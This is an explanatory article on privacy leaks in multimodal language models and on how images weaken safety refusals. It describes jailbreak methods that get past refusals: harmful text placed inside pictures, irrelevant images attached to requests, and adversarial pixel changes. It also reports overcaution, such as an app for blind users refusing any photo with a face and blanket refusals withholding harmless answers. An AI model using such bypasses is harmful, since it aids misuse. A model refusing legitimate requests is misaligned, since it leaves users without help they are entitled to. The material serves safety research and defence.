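# Privacy leakage in multimodal language models and the effect of images, audio and video on safety alignment

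## How a language model takes in pictures and sound, and what counts as a leak

A multimodal large language model accepts images, audio or video as well as text. People show these models receipts, medical letters, screenshots and family photographs, and ask questions about them. This creates a privacy problem, because a picture or recording often reveals more about the people in it than anyone meant to share. It also creates a safety problem. Developers train language models to decline certain requests and withhold certain information, but much of that training has used text, and the trained behaviour can weaken when a request includes a picture or sound. The two problems overlap when the trained behaviour is meant to protect privacy, such as refusing to name strangers in photographs. Most research on either problem dates from 2022 or later.

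### From pixels to tokens

A text-only language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers of calculation and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a text t₁, …, tₙ is the product of the factors p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), one for each token given those before it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, explains that these models, which accept images as well as text, use the same method but make each factor depend on the image too. So the image must also be converted into a sequence of lists of numbers.

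LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, does this in about the simplest way possible. It joins an existing image encoder to an existing language model, Vicuna, through a small connector (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*). The encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. It cuts a square picture 336 pixels wide into patches 14 pixels wide, which gives a grid of 24 × 24 = 576 patches. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) gives the same count for this model.

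Each patch is 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 588 numbers. The encoder multiplies these by a learned matrix to get a first representation of the patch. Further layers update each patch's representation using all the others, so that the numbers for a patch of blue cloth come to reflect that it is part of a person's sleeve. The encoder outputs 576 representations, which Vicuna cannot use directly. The connector, a two-layer network, converts each one into the form in which Vicuna receives words.

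In Qwen2.5-VL, a later model of the same general design, the converted patches then go into the language model's context just as word tokens do, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). A twenty-word question might add thirty tokens to the 576 image tokens, so the picture makes up most of the input.

An image token's list of numbers can take any values, whereas a word's list comes from a fixed table with one row per vocabulary entry. A filter that searches the user's text for forbidden words can't search image tokens, and a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice still changes the numbers.

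The number of patches limits how much the model can read. A boarding pass a tenth as wide as a 336-pixel picture spans about 34 pixels, or between two and three patches, and its print is lost. Newer designs raise this limit. LLaVA-NeXT encodes up to five views of a picture separately, for as many as 2,880 tokens, and *Don't Ask the LLM* notes that the extra detail matters most for reading text. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an open model family that accepts pictures at their own resolution. To save space, Qwen3-VL's connector merges each block of 2 × 2 neighbouring features into one token, which would turn a 24 × 24 grid into 144 tokens. Besides passing these tokens in at the input, the model adds features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model.

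### Video and sound

Video produces many more tokens than a single image, so developers sample frames from it. Video-LLaVA's standard test setting represents a whole clip with eight frames of 256 tokens each, or 2,048 tokens. For a one-minute clip, that is one frame every seven or eight seconds, and anything that happens between frames is lost. Other models keep more frames and compress them. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recent designs, describes how Kimi K2.5 averages consecutive frames patch by patch. Qwen3-VL also includes the time as ordinary text before each group of frames, which lets the model say when something happened.

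In the older approach to speech, one system transcribed the recording and a language model then worked on the transcript. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, trace the move from this approach to models with an acoustic encoder, a connector and a language model, the same three parts as in LLaVA. The encoder usually starts from a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each pitch over time, and shortens it. In Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, for instance, the encoder reduces the number of time steps eightfold.

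The change matters for privacy because a transcript contains only the words, while an encoder can also pass on the speaker's voice, including accent and mood, and background sounds. How much gets through depends on the format. Some models convert sound into discrete tokens from a fixed codebook, which discards detail, while others keep continuous values. According to Luo and colleagues, continuous values preserve tone of voice but give an attacker more to manipulate, whereas discrete tokens may drop acoustic cues that would have helped the model detect danger.

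### Models trained on images from the start

LLaVA-1.5's developers added image input after its language model was complete. Many developers now mix images into training much earlier and call the result "native", a word with no settled meaning. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, reserve it for models trained on all kinds of input at once, without starting from a finished language model or encoder. An and colleagues also apply it to Qwen3-VL, which doesn't meet that stricter definition because its developers began with a finished text model.

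Whether a model has an image encoder is separate from when its image training begins. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as natively trained on interleaved text, images and video, yet the model still has a vision encoder. In the designs that Shukor and colleagues call early fusion, only a single layer converts raw image patches before they enter the main network. They trained 457 models to compare this with late fusion, in which an encoder processes the image first. When trained from scratch with the same computing budget, both kinds performed about equally well, and the early-fusion models needed fewer parameters. According to *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), starting image training early prevents "vision laziness", in which a model relies on its knowledge of language at the expense of the image.

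This evidence does not settle whether a native model is safer. Shukor and colleagues measured how well their models predicted held-out data, but did not test which requests the models refused. An and colleagues listed only models with a publicly documented architecture, which excludes GPT, Claude and Gemini.

### Safety alignment

After its first round of training, a language model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably refuse any kind of request. Safety alignment is the training that makes it decline harmful requests and follow its developer's rules, including rules on privacy. Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate examples of good answers, some of which are refusals. Human raters then compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and further training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. After training, whoever deploys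 the model can add a system instruction, which is text placed before the conversation that might, for example, forbid a bank's assistant to read out account numbers.

The usual measure of the outcome is the refusal rate, the share of test requests that a model declines, but a low refusal rate does not necessarily mean a high rate of leaks. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test set called MM-Privacy from forms filled with invented personal data, and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "cannot assist". When they had GPT-4o classify a form by the email address, phone number or social security number on it, the model never refused, but it never produced a correct value. They suspect that the roundabout request confused the model.

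Much of this training was first done on text, partly because developers build the language model first. Qwen3-VL started from Qwen3, a text model, and its first stage of multimodal training, on about 67 billion tokens, adjusted only the connector and left the language model unchanged. Written requests, answers and raters' choices are also easy to produce in bulk, whereas a picture that ought to trigger a refusal may be private, distressing or illegal to hold. Even the early data for teaching models to talk about pictures came from text. For the original LLaVA, a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers from captions and object positions.

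Liu and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5 on 558,000 image-text pairs and 665,000 instruction examples. The datasets they list as additions cover questions about pictures, reading text in pictures, locating objects, and ordinary text conversations. None is a collection of pictures with requests that the model should decline. Experiments from 2023 onwards showed that refusals often do not carry over to requests with pictures, even though the connector delivers pictures in the same form as words.

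### Four kinds of leak

A holiday photograph might show a woman facing the camera and holding a boarding pass, with a café and a row of houses behind her.

Disclosure is a leak in which the model repeats sensitive information from its current input, as when a user asks for a description and the model writes out the name and booking number on the pass. It depends as much on how well the model reads images as on its safety training. Among the open models that Chen and colleagues tested, only one gave out the requested details in more than half of the cases on any task, which they attribute largely to the other models' failure to read the text. A better image encoder could raise disclosure rates with no change in safety training.

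Suppose instead that the pass is turned away, and the model still gives the woman's name because a captioned portrait of her was in its training data. This is retention, a leak of information that the model memorised in training. Chen and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for what a model memorises in fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training. To test for it, they trained models on one set of invented personal details, then showed them forms containing different ones, so any detail from the first set that appeared in an answer had to come from memory. Without a control like this, a correct answer is weak evidence of memorisation, because the model may have read it off the picture or guessed.

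The street in the photograph allows inference, in which the model works out a personal fact that the input doesn't state. No sign names the town, but the roofs, shutters and café furniture may narrow it down. The model could also conclude from a date on the pass that the woman's home was empty that week.

Identity linkage means connecting separate pieces of information to the same person. The model might match the face in the photograph to one on a company website, and so link the flight, the town and the employer to one woman. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a test built around this threat, with 40 invented people, 1,119 images and 36 kinds of sensitive attribute. It distinguishes linkage from reading details out of a record that already names the person, because in linkage the model has to make the connection itself.

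Sun and colleagues' definition has two steps. A function Φ takes an input x and returns the set of private attributes that the model finds in it. A second function Ψ takes those attributes, together with the context, and returns either a particular person or nobody. If Ψ(Φ(x)) = i*, where i* is the person at risk, the harm has a value λ. Otherwise it has a value ε, which they take to be far smaller than λ, so an address that is not linked to a particular person does little harm. This is reasonable for a stranger's picture found online, but it fits poorly when the user already knows who is in the photograph and lacks only one fact about her, such as the street where she is staying. The model can then cause all the harm by inferring that fact, without identifying anyone.

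### When a leak is a privacy violation

These four terms describe where information comes from, but not whether anyone has been wronged. To judge that, many researchers in this field use contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Nissenbaum proposed the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, which the main existing theories handled poorly.

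In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, a later statement of the theory, Nissenbaum (2019) names five things to specify before judging a flow of information: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, which she calls the transmission principle. Tenants show landlords their bank statements without any loss of privacy. Nissenbaum denies that a leak of data is in itself a harm. She also uses these five things to identify changes that people might otherwise miss. A street camera records only what any passer-by could see, but it changes the transmission principle, because people in the street can see a passer-by looking at them but cannot see who is watching through the camera.

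If the woman in the photograph uploads it herself and asks for her booking number because she has lost the email, answering her does not violate her privacy. She is the sender, the recipient and the subject, and the information is shared at her own request. A refusal would only be unhelpful. If a stranger who found the picture online asks the same question, the model receives the same input and may give the same answer, but this flow of information is a violation because the recipient and the terms are different.

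Chen and colleagues, who built MM-Privacy, take the stricter view that a model creates a privacy problem whenever it reads out private data from a picture it is given. They argue that turning the picture into text is processing of personal data, that European data protection law requires consent for it, and that a provider may pass replies on to its vendors. The legal argument is weak because the provision they quote requires "at least one" of several grounds, and consent is only the first. A person who uploads her own document and asks about it also has a good claim to have consented. The concern about vendors is stronger, though the provider already holds the picture and the reply adds only a more searchable copy.

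The disagreement affects how to read the results. Some MM-Privacy requests come from a bank employee handling a loan application or an employer checking a new worker's right to work, and the test counts a correct answer as a successful attack. By Nissenbaum's standard, many of those answers would be appropriate because reading such forms is part of the job. High disclosure rates on such tests therefore show what a model will read out, but not how often the disclosure wrongs someone.

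Applying the theory to photographs raises further difficulties. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) considers requests to identify where a picture was taken when it shows a public landmark and when it shows a private home. A precise answer suits the landmark but may expose the people who live in the home. The paper uses three levels of disclosure: no answer or nothing finer than, say, a continent; a country or city; and an exact place. The contents of the picture alone determine which level is right. This makes the rule testable but leaves out who is asking and why, two of the things Nissenbaum requires. A picture of a house, for example, may come from a burglar or from the owner's estate agent. Nissenbaum also warns against treating a place as a context. A hospital is usually a setting for health care,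 but the building does not determine which norms apply.

A chatbot seldom has information about the context in which it is being used. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that older systems each served one purpose, so a developer could choose privacy rules to match, while a single chatbot now handles grammar, medicine and law. They reviewed 31 papers on protecting what users send to language models and found that more than three quarters proposed one method for every use. All eleven publicly available tools they examined did the same.

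A model can represent the right norm internally and still violate it. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) found that the internal representations of text models separate appropriate from inappropriate information flows almost perfectly, yet the same models' outputs leaked private information in up to 42.5% of test scenarios.

Inference poses a problem for the theory. Nissenbaum compares data to a food chain, in which people derive higher-order facts from lower-order ones, and asks whether the norms for lower-order facts are adequate for what others derive from them. Friends share holiday pictures freely because a row of houses seems to reveal nothing. If a model can infer the address from the houses, the norm that permitted the sharing rests on an assumption that is no longer true.

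### Who is harmed

The person harmed may be the user, a bystander or someone in the training data, and each has different means of protection. A user is harmed when information from her own files reaches the company that runs the model, an eavesdropper, or a third party the model messages on her behalf. Ganesh and colleagues are concerned with this harm and set aside leaks of training data. The user at least has some control, since she can crop the picture or decide not to upload it.

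A bystander doesn't get to choose whether a photograph is uploaded. If a friend uploads the holiday photograph, the woman in it and the man at the café table behind her are both bystanders. The friend's consent doesn't cover them, and they aren't in the conversation to object. *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests language models on text in which one piece of information concerns several people, and notes that an earlier benchmark, PrivacyLens, included such cases without separating them from the rest. Photographs of public places nearly always concern several people too. Warning the user before an upload does little for the man at the table, whose privacy depends on what the model declines to say.

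A model can reveal information it memorised from a picture in its training data to anyone who uses it, even if the person pictured has no connection with the user or the conversation. Taking the original picture off the web does not remove what the model has memorised. The remedies are up to the developer, who can filter the data before training or use unlearning, which means changing the trained model so that it no longer gives out the information. The person pictured may never find out that she needs either remedy, because the leak happens in a stranger's chat.

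## 2022 to 2023: faces in training data and the launch of GPT-4V

Before chatbots could accept pictures, researchers had evidence that models trained on captioned photographs learn who is in them. This evidence came from CLIP, whose image encoder LLaVA-1.5 uses. CLIP's developers had noticed that it could identify celebrities by name, but nobody had measured how many pictures of a person it needed to do this, or what this ability revealed about the training data.

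### Testing whether CLIP has seen a face

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on captioned pictures from the web. They learn to give a picture a representation closer to that of its own caption than to those of other captions. Given a picture and several captions, the trained model scores how well each caption fits. If the training data repeatedly paired a woman's face with her name, CLIP should score a caption containing her name higher than captions with other names when given a picture of her.

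*Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) used this for a form of membership inference, which tests whether a particular item or person was in a model's training data. Earlier tests mostly looked for a single item, such as one photograph, but this one looks for a person, whichever photographs of her the developer used. The tester needs some photographs of her, her real name and the ability to query the model, but no access to its internal workings.

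In the experiments, the tester put each of 1,000 candidate names into 21 differently worded captions. For a photograph xᵢ and a wording j, the model predicts the name z that maximises the similarity s(xᵢ, tⱼ(z)), where tⱼ(z) is the caption containing that name. The name predicted for the most photographs becomes the answer for that wording. The score S is the number of wordings for which the answer is the person's real name. If S is at least 1, the tester concludes that the person was in the training data.

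A model guessing at random would pick the right name for a photograph one time in a thousand. Hintersdorf and colleagues argue that such guesses would almost never agree on the right name across many photographs. Their calculation assumes that the guesses are independent, but guesses about thirty photographs of one face are correlated, because a model that wrongly associates the face with some name will tend to repeat the mistake. The false-positive rate therefore has to be measured on people absent from the training data.

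People absent from the training data were hard to find. The first experiments used three public CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images. The researchers searched the captions for the names of 507 well-known actors and found all of them. They also found the names of ten of 18 other European performers, chosen because English-language websites would seldom mention them. The final sample had 144 people whose names appeared fewer than 300 times and only eight whose names did not appear. With 30 photographs per person, the test detected more than 69% of the 144 and wrongly flagged none of the eight. Eight people are too few to establish a low error rate, because a test that wrongly flagged 30% of absent people would still get all eight right about one time in seventeen.

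The second set of experiments is stronger because the researchers controlled who was in the data. They trained 18 CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, a set of 2.8 million captioned images whose publishers had replaced names with general words such as "actor". They used face recognition to choose 200 actors who rarely or never appeared in the set, then added captioned pictures of 100 of them. When they added 75 pictures of each person, the test detected more than 95% of the added actors and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the others.

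The test often worked with far fewer pictures. When the 2.8 million training pictures included ten of each person, it detected about two people in three. With one picture of each person, it still detected 24.9% in one model design. In LAION-400M, 25 to 50 pictures of a person among 400 million were enough for the test to detect about three people in five with the largest of the three models.

A positive result is therefore good evidence that someone was in the data, but a negative result is only weak evidence that she was not. *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (2023), which uses the same test to evaluate a defence, assumes that CLIP cannot name anyone absent from its training data. This is slightly too strong, given the few false positives. The larger uncertainty is about private individuals, because the researchers tested only celebrities, partly to avoid exposing anyone else. A private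 person may share her name with hundreds of others and may appear in the data only once, and the test misses three in four people who appear once.

Someone could use the test to learn a sensitive fact about a man, for example that his picture is in a dataset of patients with a particular disease. The man could also run it on himself and demand that the developer delete his data. In both cases the tester must already have the man's name, so the model doesn't reveal it. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that the result could serve as evidence in court. They also thought that a similar method might name strangers, but left that to later work. A chatbot that uses CLIP's image encoder does not automatically gain CLIP's ability to match names to faces. LLaVA-1.5 keeps the image encoder but discards the text encoder, so its language model has to learn which name goes with which face.

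### What OpenAI tested before releasing GPT-4V

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 with vision (GPT-4V) in 2022, largely on text and images from the internet, and gave small groups access from March 2023. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* reported that July that, according to OpenAI policy researcher Sandhini Agarwal, the model could mainly identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It recognised Sam Altman, the chief executive, but not other employees. This fits the CLIP results, in which detection rose with the number of captioned pictures. Agarwal added that the model might invent a name for someone who was borderline famous, or give another person's name. The company also faced legal risk because Illinois and European countries require consent to use biometric data such as faceprints.

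OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, a safety report dated 25 September 2023, gives the fullest account of the company's response. It reports refusal rates and accuracy, meaning how often the model picked the right answer from five options.

To test whether GPT-4V would identify people, OpenAI used public collections of photographs of celebrities and members of Congress, and pictures of employees to represent semi-private and private individuals. It reported that it could steer the model to refuse more than 98% of identification requests and reduce its accuracy to 0%. Random guessing among five options would score about 20%, so the 0% reflects refusals and does not show how many faces the model could still recognise. OpenAI did not report how many photographs it used or how well the refusals worked when users tried to get around them. Later benchmarks tested person identification in other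 models.

OpenAI also measured how accurately the model recognised gender, race and age, and found similar accuracy across demographic groups. This finding is relevant to concerns about bias, because earlier face recognition systems had performed worse for some races. It does not reduce the privacy risk, because a model that is equally accurate for every group can reveal the traits of people in all of them. OpenAI acknowledged that equal accuracy could still lead to harm, and made the model refuse most requests to identify such traits.

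OpenAI also tested for what it calls ungrounded inferences, which are conclusions about a person that neither the picture nor the text justifies, such as which of two people is more dangerous or what someone's personality is like. Early versions of the model drew such conclusions readily, and one that was asked to advise a woman based on her picture focused on her weight. OpenAI collected cases from outside testers, had people review them and trained the model to decline. In the company's tests, the model then refused 100% of such requests.

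That figure covers requests with different risks. A baseless guess about someone's personality spreads a stereotype, while a correct conclusion about their employer reveals a fact about them. One of OpenAI's examples is a question about a woman's job, which a model can sometimes answer correctly from a uniform or a name badge, so refusing all such questions will withhold some harmless answers. OpenAI called the approach conservative and hoped to relax it in low-risk settings.

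OpenAI relied on the model's limited ability at geolocation, which means working out where a photograph was taken. It judged that in most cases the model could identify no more than the city, which made it less likely that anyone could find a person's precise location with the model alone. Even knowing the city can help a violent partner find someone who is hiding from them. OpenAI published no accuracy figure for geolocation and did not list location among the things the model refuses to infer from pictures of people. Its reasoning would no longer hold if models could locate photographs more precisely, and researchers have since tested newer models on finer locations.

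The remaining tests concerned harmful requests that users put in a picture to get past filters on typed text. OpenAI made screenshots of a large set of known jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a model past its refusals. It also built training examples in which pictures replaced one or two harmful words of a written request. After training on these, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. It refused purely written requests as well as the underlying language model did, so by this measure adding vision had not weakened those refusals.

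OpenAI then added a check outside the model. Software reads any text in an uploaded picture, and a moderation system scores that text for harmful content. With this check and the extra training, the refusal rate on screenshots of disallowed requests reached the company's target of 100%. Because the figure combines both, it does not measure how often the model would have refused by itself. The check also cannot detect harmful meaning that is not written out in the picture.

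### Be My Eyes and the cost of refusing

A refusal rate counts every refusal as a success, even if the answer would have harmed nobody. Blind users were the first to be affected by these unnecessary refusals. In March 2023, Be My Eyes, whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers, began testing a tool that used GPT-4V to describe users' photographs. OpenAI reports that the pilot started with nearly 200 testers. By September, 16,000 people were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

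Jonathan Mosen, an early tester who is blind and heads an employment agency, used the tool to tell the shampoo from the conditioner in a hotel bathroom. Deccan Herald reported that the app then stopped giving him information about people's faces, citing privacy. He felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person. Microsoft, which was testing the same technology in its Bing chatbot, also blurred faces.

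In September the app went from blurring faces to rejecting any picture that contained one, according to Redmond, who described the episode on the website of Vision Ireland, a sight-loss organisation. Users argued angrily in their Facebook groups. On 18 September, Be My Eyes sided with its users in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). It said it wanted basic descriptions of faces, not identification, which raised harder legal questions. Without descriptions, blind people had trouble checking their own appearance or enjoying family photographs. Redmond reports that the descriptions came back the next morning, and that the company's chief executive would only confirm that the feature was working.

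Contextual integrity gives the users a strong case when the person they are asking about is in front of them, because any sighted person there can already see the face. It is less clear that the norm that allows people to see a face also covers sending a picture of it to a technology company. A useful description of a stranger may well also include age and race, which are among the traits OpenAI trained the released model not to give.

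Redmond says that the app once gave him a person's name without his asking. This happened before the public launch, so OpenAI may have fixed it. OpenAI's 98% refusal rate would not have captured the problem, because that test measured responses to requests for a name.

OpenAI said it was designing safeguards to let Be My Eyes describe faces without naming anyone, and hoped to eventually find a way for blind users to identify people too. It left open whether models should name public figures such as Alan Turing in pictures, and whether visually impaired users should receive special consideration. Contextual integrity is a reason to give them such consideration, and a dedicated app gives the model some evidence of who is asking and why, although a sighted person could install it too.

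### How little research there was

Independent researchers had published little on these questions. Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models*, classified 22 studies of privacy attacks and called leakage across images and text "a largely unexplored area". They were particularly worried about medical uses, such as writing reports about patients. Yan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On Protecting the Data Privacy of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, collected 91 papers and wrote that the gap existed because most researchers had concentrated on text models, multimodal models were newer, and mixtures of images, sound and text were harder to analyse.

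Both surveys were about language models, so they could easily miss work on CLIP such as the identity inference test. *Unbridled Icarus* (Fan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is better evidence of a gap because it specifically surveyed the dangers of image inputs. Of the 23 attacks it compared, eleven aimed to get past a model's refusals and only one aimed to breach privacy. It found "only a few studies" of privacy in multimodal models, and described safety alignment across text and images as largely unexplored too. More studies have followed, including *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI* (2025), the MultiPriv test by Sun and colleagues, *MPCI-Bench* (2026) and *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026), although Chen and colleagues still considered the risks "insufficiently studied" in 2026.

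## 2023 to 2026: why refusals learned from text weaken when an image is added

OpenAI's tests before the launch of GPT-4V suggested that adding vision need not weaken a model's refusals of text-only requests. But most models that researchers have tested refuse less often when a picture is attached to the same request, and some hardly refuse at all.

Adding an image can weaken refusals in three ways. An ordinary picture can lower the refusal rate even if it has nothing to do with the request. A user can move the harmful part of a request from the text into the picture, so that the text alone seems harmless. An attacker can also adjust a picture's pixels until it weakens the refusals of the particular model under attack.

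An attacker with access to a model's internals can make optimised pictures of this last kind by changing pixels in tiny steps and tracking the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that such pictures seldom worked on models other than those used to make them, so they pose less of a danger to closed models. Exploiting the other two effects requires little skill and no access to the model's internals.

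### Adding an irrelevant picture

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, measured how an irrelevant picture affects the safety of a model's answers. They tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and a similar model, ShareGPT4V. Their main test set, VLSafe, has 1,110 harmful written requests, each paired with a harmless picture that isn't needed to answer it. They sent every request in five forms: with its own picture, with a blank picture, with the picture obscured by random noise, with a written caption instead of the picture, and alone. Another language model, Llama 3.1, judged whether each answer was safe.

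The smaller LLaVA model gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the requests sent without pictures and 61.5% of those sent with their pictures. The rate was 56.9% with a blank picture and 57.2% with a noisy one, so the picture's content made little difference. Replacing the picture with a caption that conveyed similar content gave a rate of only 5.5%. In the larger model, the unsafe rate rose from 0.7% without pictures to 31.8% with the real pictures and 38.5% with a blank one.

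The gap was narrower on 330 jailbreak prompts, where the smaller model's unsafe rate rose from 12.7% without a picture to 21.5% with one. Adding a picture makes less difference when the request alone already gets past the refusals learned from text. All three models use the same language model and the same type of encoder, so these results alone don't show that other designs behave the same way.

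### Moving the harm into the picture

MM-SafetyBench, a widely used test set, moves the harmful content from the text into the image. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes its images as computer-generated scenes related to the topic, with harmful keywords printed underneath. The accompanying text refers to the image instead of naming the harmful activity. The test set also includes a text-only version of each request, so researchers can compare the two.

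*MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) made this comparison with 972 matched pairs from eight categories of harm. It tested four open models and two closed ones, and used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each answer was a refusal.

| Model | Refused as text | Refused with picture | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.56% | 0.62% | 40.94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.35% | 4.01% | 26.34 |
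| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.00% | 49.79% | 32.21 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.23% | 49.28% | 26.95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (closed) | 83.02% | 57.00% | 26.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (closed) | 69.03% | 46.91% | 22.12 |

The open models' average refusal rate fell 31.61 percentage points, from 57.5% to 25.9%, or by more than half. The closed models' rate fell by about a third. Part of the fall may come from the mere presence of an image, since the image versions both add an image and move the harmful content into it. Zhang and colleagues did not test the text requests with blank images, which would have separated the two effects.

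The exact size of the fall is also uncertain because two of the paper's results conflict. Later in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5, without any repair, refused 25.39% of 772 picture requests taken from the same 972. That is 196 refusals, but the 0.62% rate on the full set amounts to only six. The judging or the settings must have differed between the two runs. The direction of the change is more reliable than the absolute figures, because all six models moved the same way.

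A fall in refusals also overstates the rise in harmful answers. In that later run, the four open models refused between 25% and 61% of the picture requests, but a safety classifier, Llama Guard, rated between 61% and 90% of their answers harmless. Some of those answers were probably too vague to help anyone. Wang and colleagues also got lower attack success rates with a similar classifier, because it did not label some of the topics in their test sets as harmful.

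### The shift away from text

Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker refusals to a change in the model's internal representations when a request includes an image. The language model learned to refuse from text, and its developers trained the image encoder separately, so an input with image tokens may produce representations unlike any for which the model learned to refuse. To check for this difference, the researchers recorded the final-layer representation of the last input token, which determines how the answer begins. In a two-dimensional plot, the representations of inputs with images formed clusters apart from those of inputs without them, even when the image was blank.

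They then wrote the shift as a formula. Let h(x) be the representation of a written request x by itself, h(x, img) its representation with a picture, and h(x, img′) its representation with a meaningless picture. Then

h(x, img) = h*(x, img) + α[h(x, img′) − h(x)]

Here h* is the ideal representation, which contains the information from the picture without the displacement that pictures cause. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the displacement. Solving for h* gives the repair:

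h*(x, img) = h(x, img) + α[h(x) − h(x, img′)]

Suppose, as an invented example, that a representation has only two numbers. The first measures how strongly the model detects a reason to refuse, and the model refuses when it is at least 5. The second records what the picture shows. A harmful request alone has the representation (6, 0), so the model refuses. Adding a blank picture changes the representation to (2, 1), a shift of (−4, 1). With a real photograph instead, the representation is (2.5, 4), and the model answers because 2.5 is below 5. Subtracting the full shift from this gives (2.5 + 4, 4 − 1) = (6.5, 3), so the model refuses again, and most of the information about the photograph remains.

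In the smaller LLaVA model, subtracting a shift calculated separately for each request cut the unsafe rate on VLSafe from 61.5% to 3.2%, close to the 1.9% for text alone. Using one average direction for all requests cut it to 5.4%. This is good evidence that the shift contributes to the loss of refusals. It does not establish that the refusal behaviour learned from text still works when a picture is present, because a correction that made the model more likely to refuse any request would also lower the unsafe rate.

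Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly. In one layer of each of four models, they compared the representations of harmless text requests with those of harmful text requests that the model had refused. The difference gave them a direction, d, associated with refusing. When they pushed the representations of 50 harmless requests with pictures along d, the models refused between 68% and 92% of these requests. Pushes of the same size in the opposite direction led to refusals in at most 8% of cases, and pushes of that size at right angles to d in at most 18%. So a direction found entirely from text can trigger refusals of requests with pictures.

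They also estimated how far along d a request has to lie before the model refuses. For 20 harmless requests they found the smallest push that turned an answer into a refusal, and took the median, τ, as the threshold. The position of a picture request is

s = (e − μ) · d

where e is its representation and μ is the average for harmless picture requests. If s is greater than τ, the request lies in the refusal region. In Qwen2.5-VL, 91.6% of harmful text requests lay in that region but only 42.6% of their picture versions did. In LLaVA-1.5 the share went from 31.9% to zero. These shares roughly follow the refusal rates in the table.

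Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models keep their ability to refuse and that pictures move requests to the wrong side of the boundary. The experiments support the first claim well. The second is a little too simple, because the researchers had to estimate separate thresholds for text and pictures. A picture changes both where a request lies and how far along d it must lie for the model to refuse it.

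### Too few refusals in visual training

Wang and colleagues attribute the shift to the training data. Nearly every example in a typical visual training set ends with a helpful answer, so a model trained on such data could learn to always answer when there is a picture. They call this a compliance bias.

To find out what safety training has to contain, researchers mixed VLGuard, an existing set of 2,000 safety examples, with 5,000 ordinary examples. Training on this mixture cut the success rate of MM-SafetyBench attacks on four models from over 96% to under 0.4%. The researchers then removed VLGuard's supposed strengths one at a time. They replaced its harmful pictures with unrelated ones, dropped the harmless questions that accompany the harmful ones, and cut its detailed explanations to a one-sentence refusal. Attack success on MM-SafetyBench stayed below 3% in every version. The main exception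 to these low rates was on FigStep, a test that presents harmful requests as writing inside a picture. After training with unrelated pictures, a version of LLaVA-NeXT built on Llama 3 still answered 38.4% of those requests.

The next experiment used no harmful content. Wang and colleagues took 2,000 harmless questions about medical images, replaced each answer with a flat refusal, and again added 5,000 ordinary examples. After this training, the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 answered 5.6% of MM-SafetyBench requests instead of 96.4%, and 0.2% of FigStep requests instead of 100%.

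Refusals made up 2,000 of the 7,000 training examples, or 28.6%. After training, the model refused nearly all of the harmful requests, and its accuracy on ordinary visual questions barely changed. If it had only learned to refuse 28.6% of requests regardless of content, it would still have answered about 71% of the harmful ones, and its accuracy would have dropped sharply. It must already have had some ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which visual training had obscured but not erased. The researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases, which is a weakness because the training taught the model only how to begin a refusal. An answer that opened with an apology and then complied would have counted as safe.

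The share of refusals in the training data appears to matter more than their number. The researchers added about 13,000 refusals to LLaVA-1.5's original visual training data, more than six times as many as in the successful experiment, but these made up only 2% of the data. The model still answered 58.9% of MM-SafetyBench requests and 99.4% of FigStep requests. Raising the share to 5% did not help.

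The data explanation is compatible with the shift, because training a model to answer every request that comes with a picture could move those requests out of the refusal region. Nobody has shown this link in these experiments, since Liu and colleagues studied finished models and Wang and colleagues looked only at outputs. Measuring the shift before and after visual training, with different shares of refusals in the training data, would test it.

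### Whether the model recognises the harm

Zhang and colleagues ran two checks and concluded that models do detect harmful intent in pictures. This counts against a third explanation, that refusals weaken because the model fails to detect that intent. If that were the cause, restoring the model's old refusal behaviour would help little, because nothing would trigger it.
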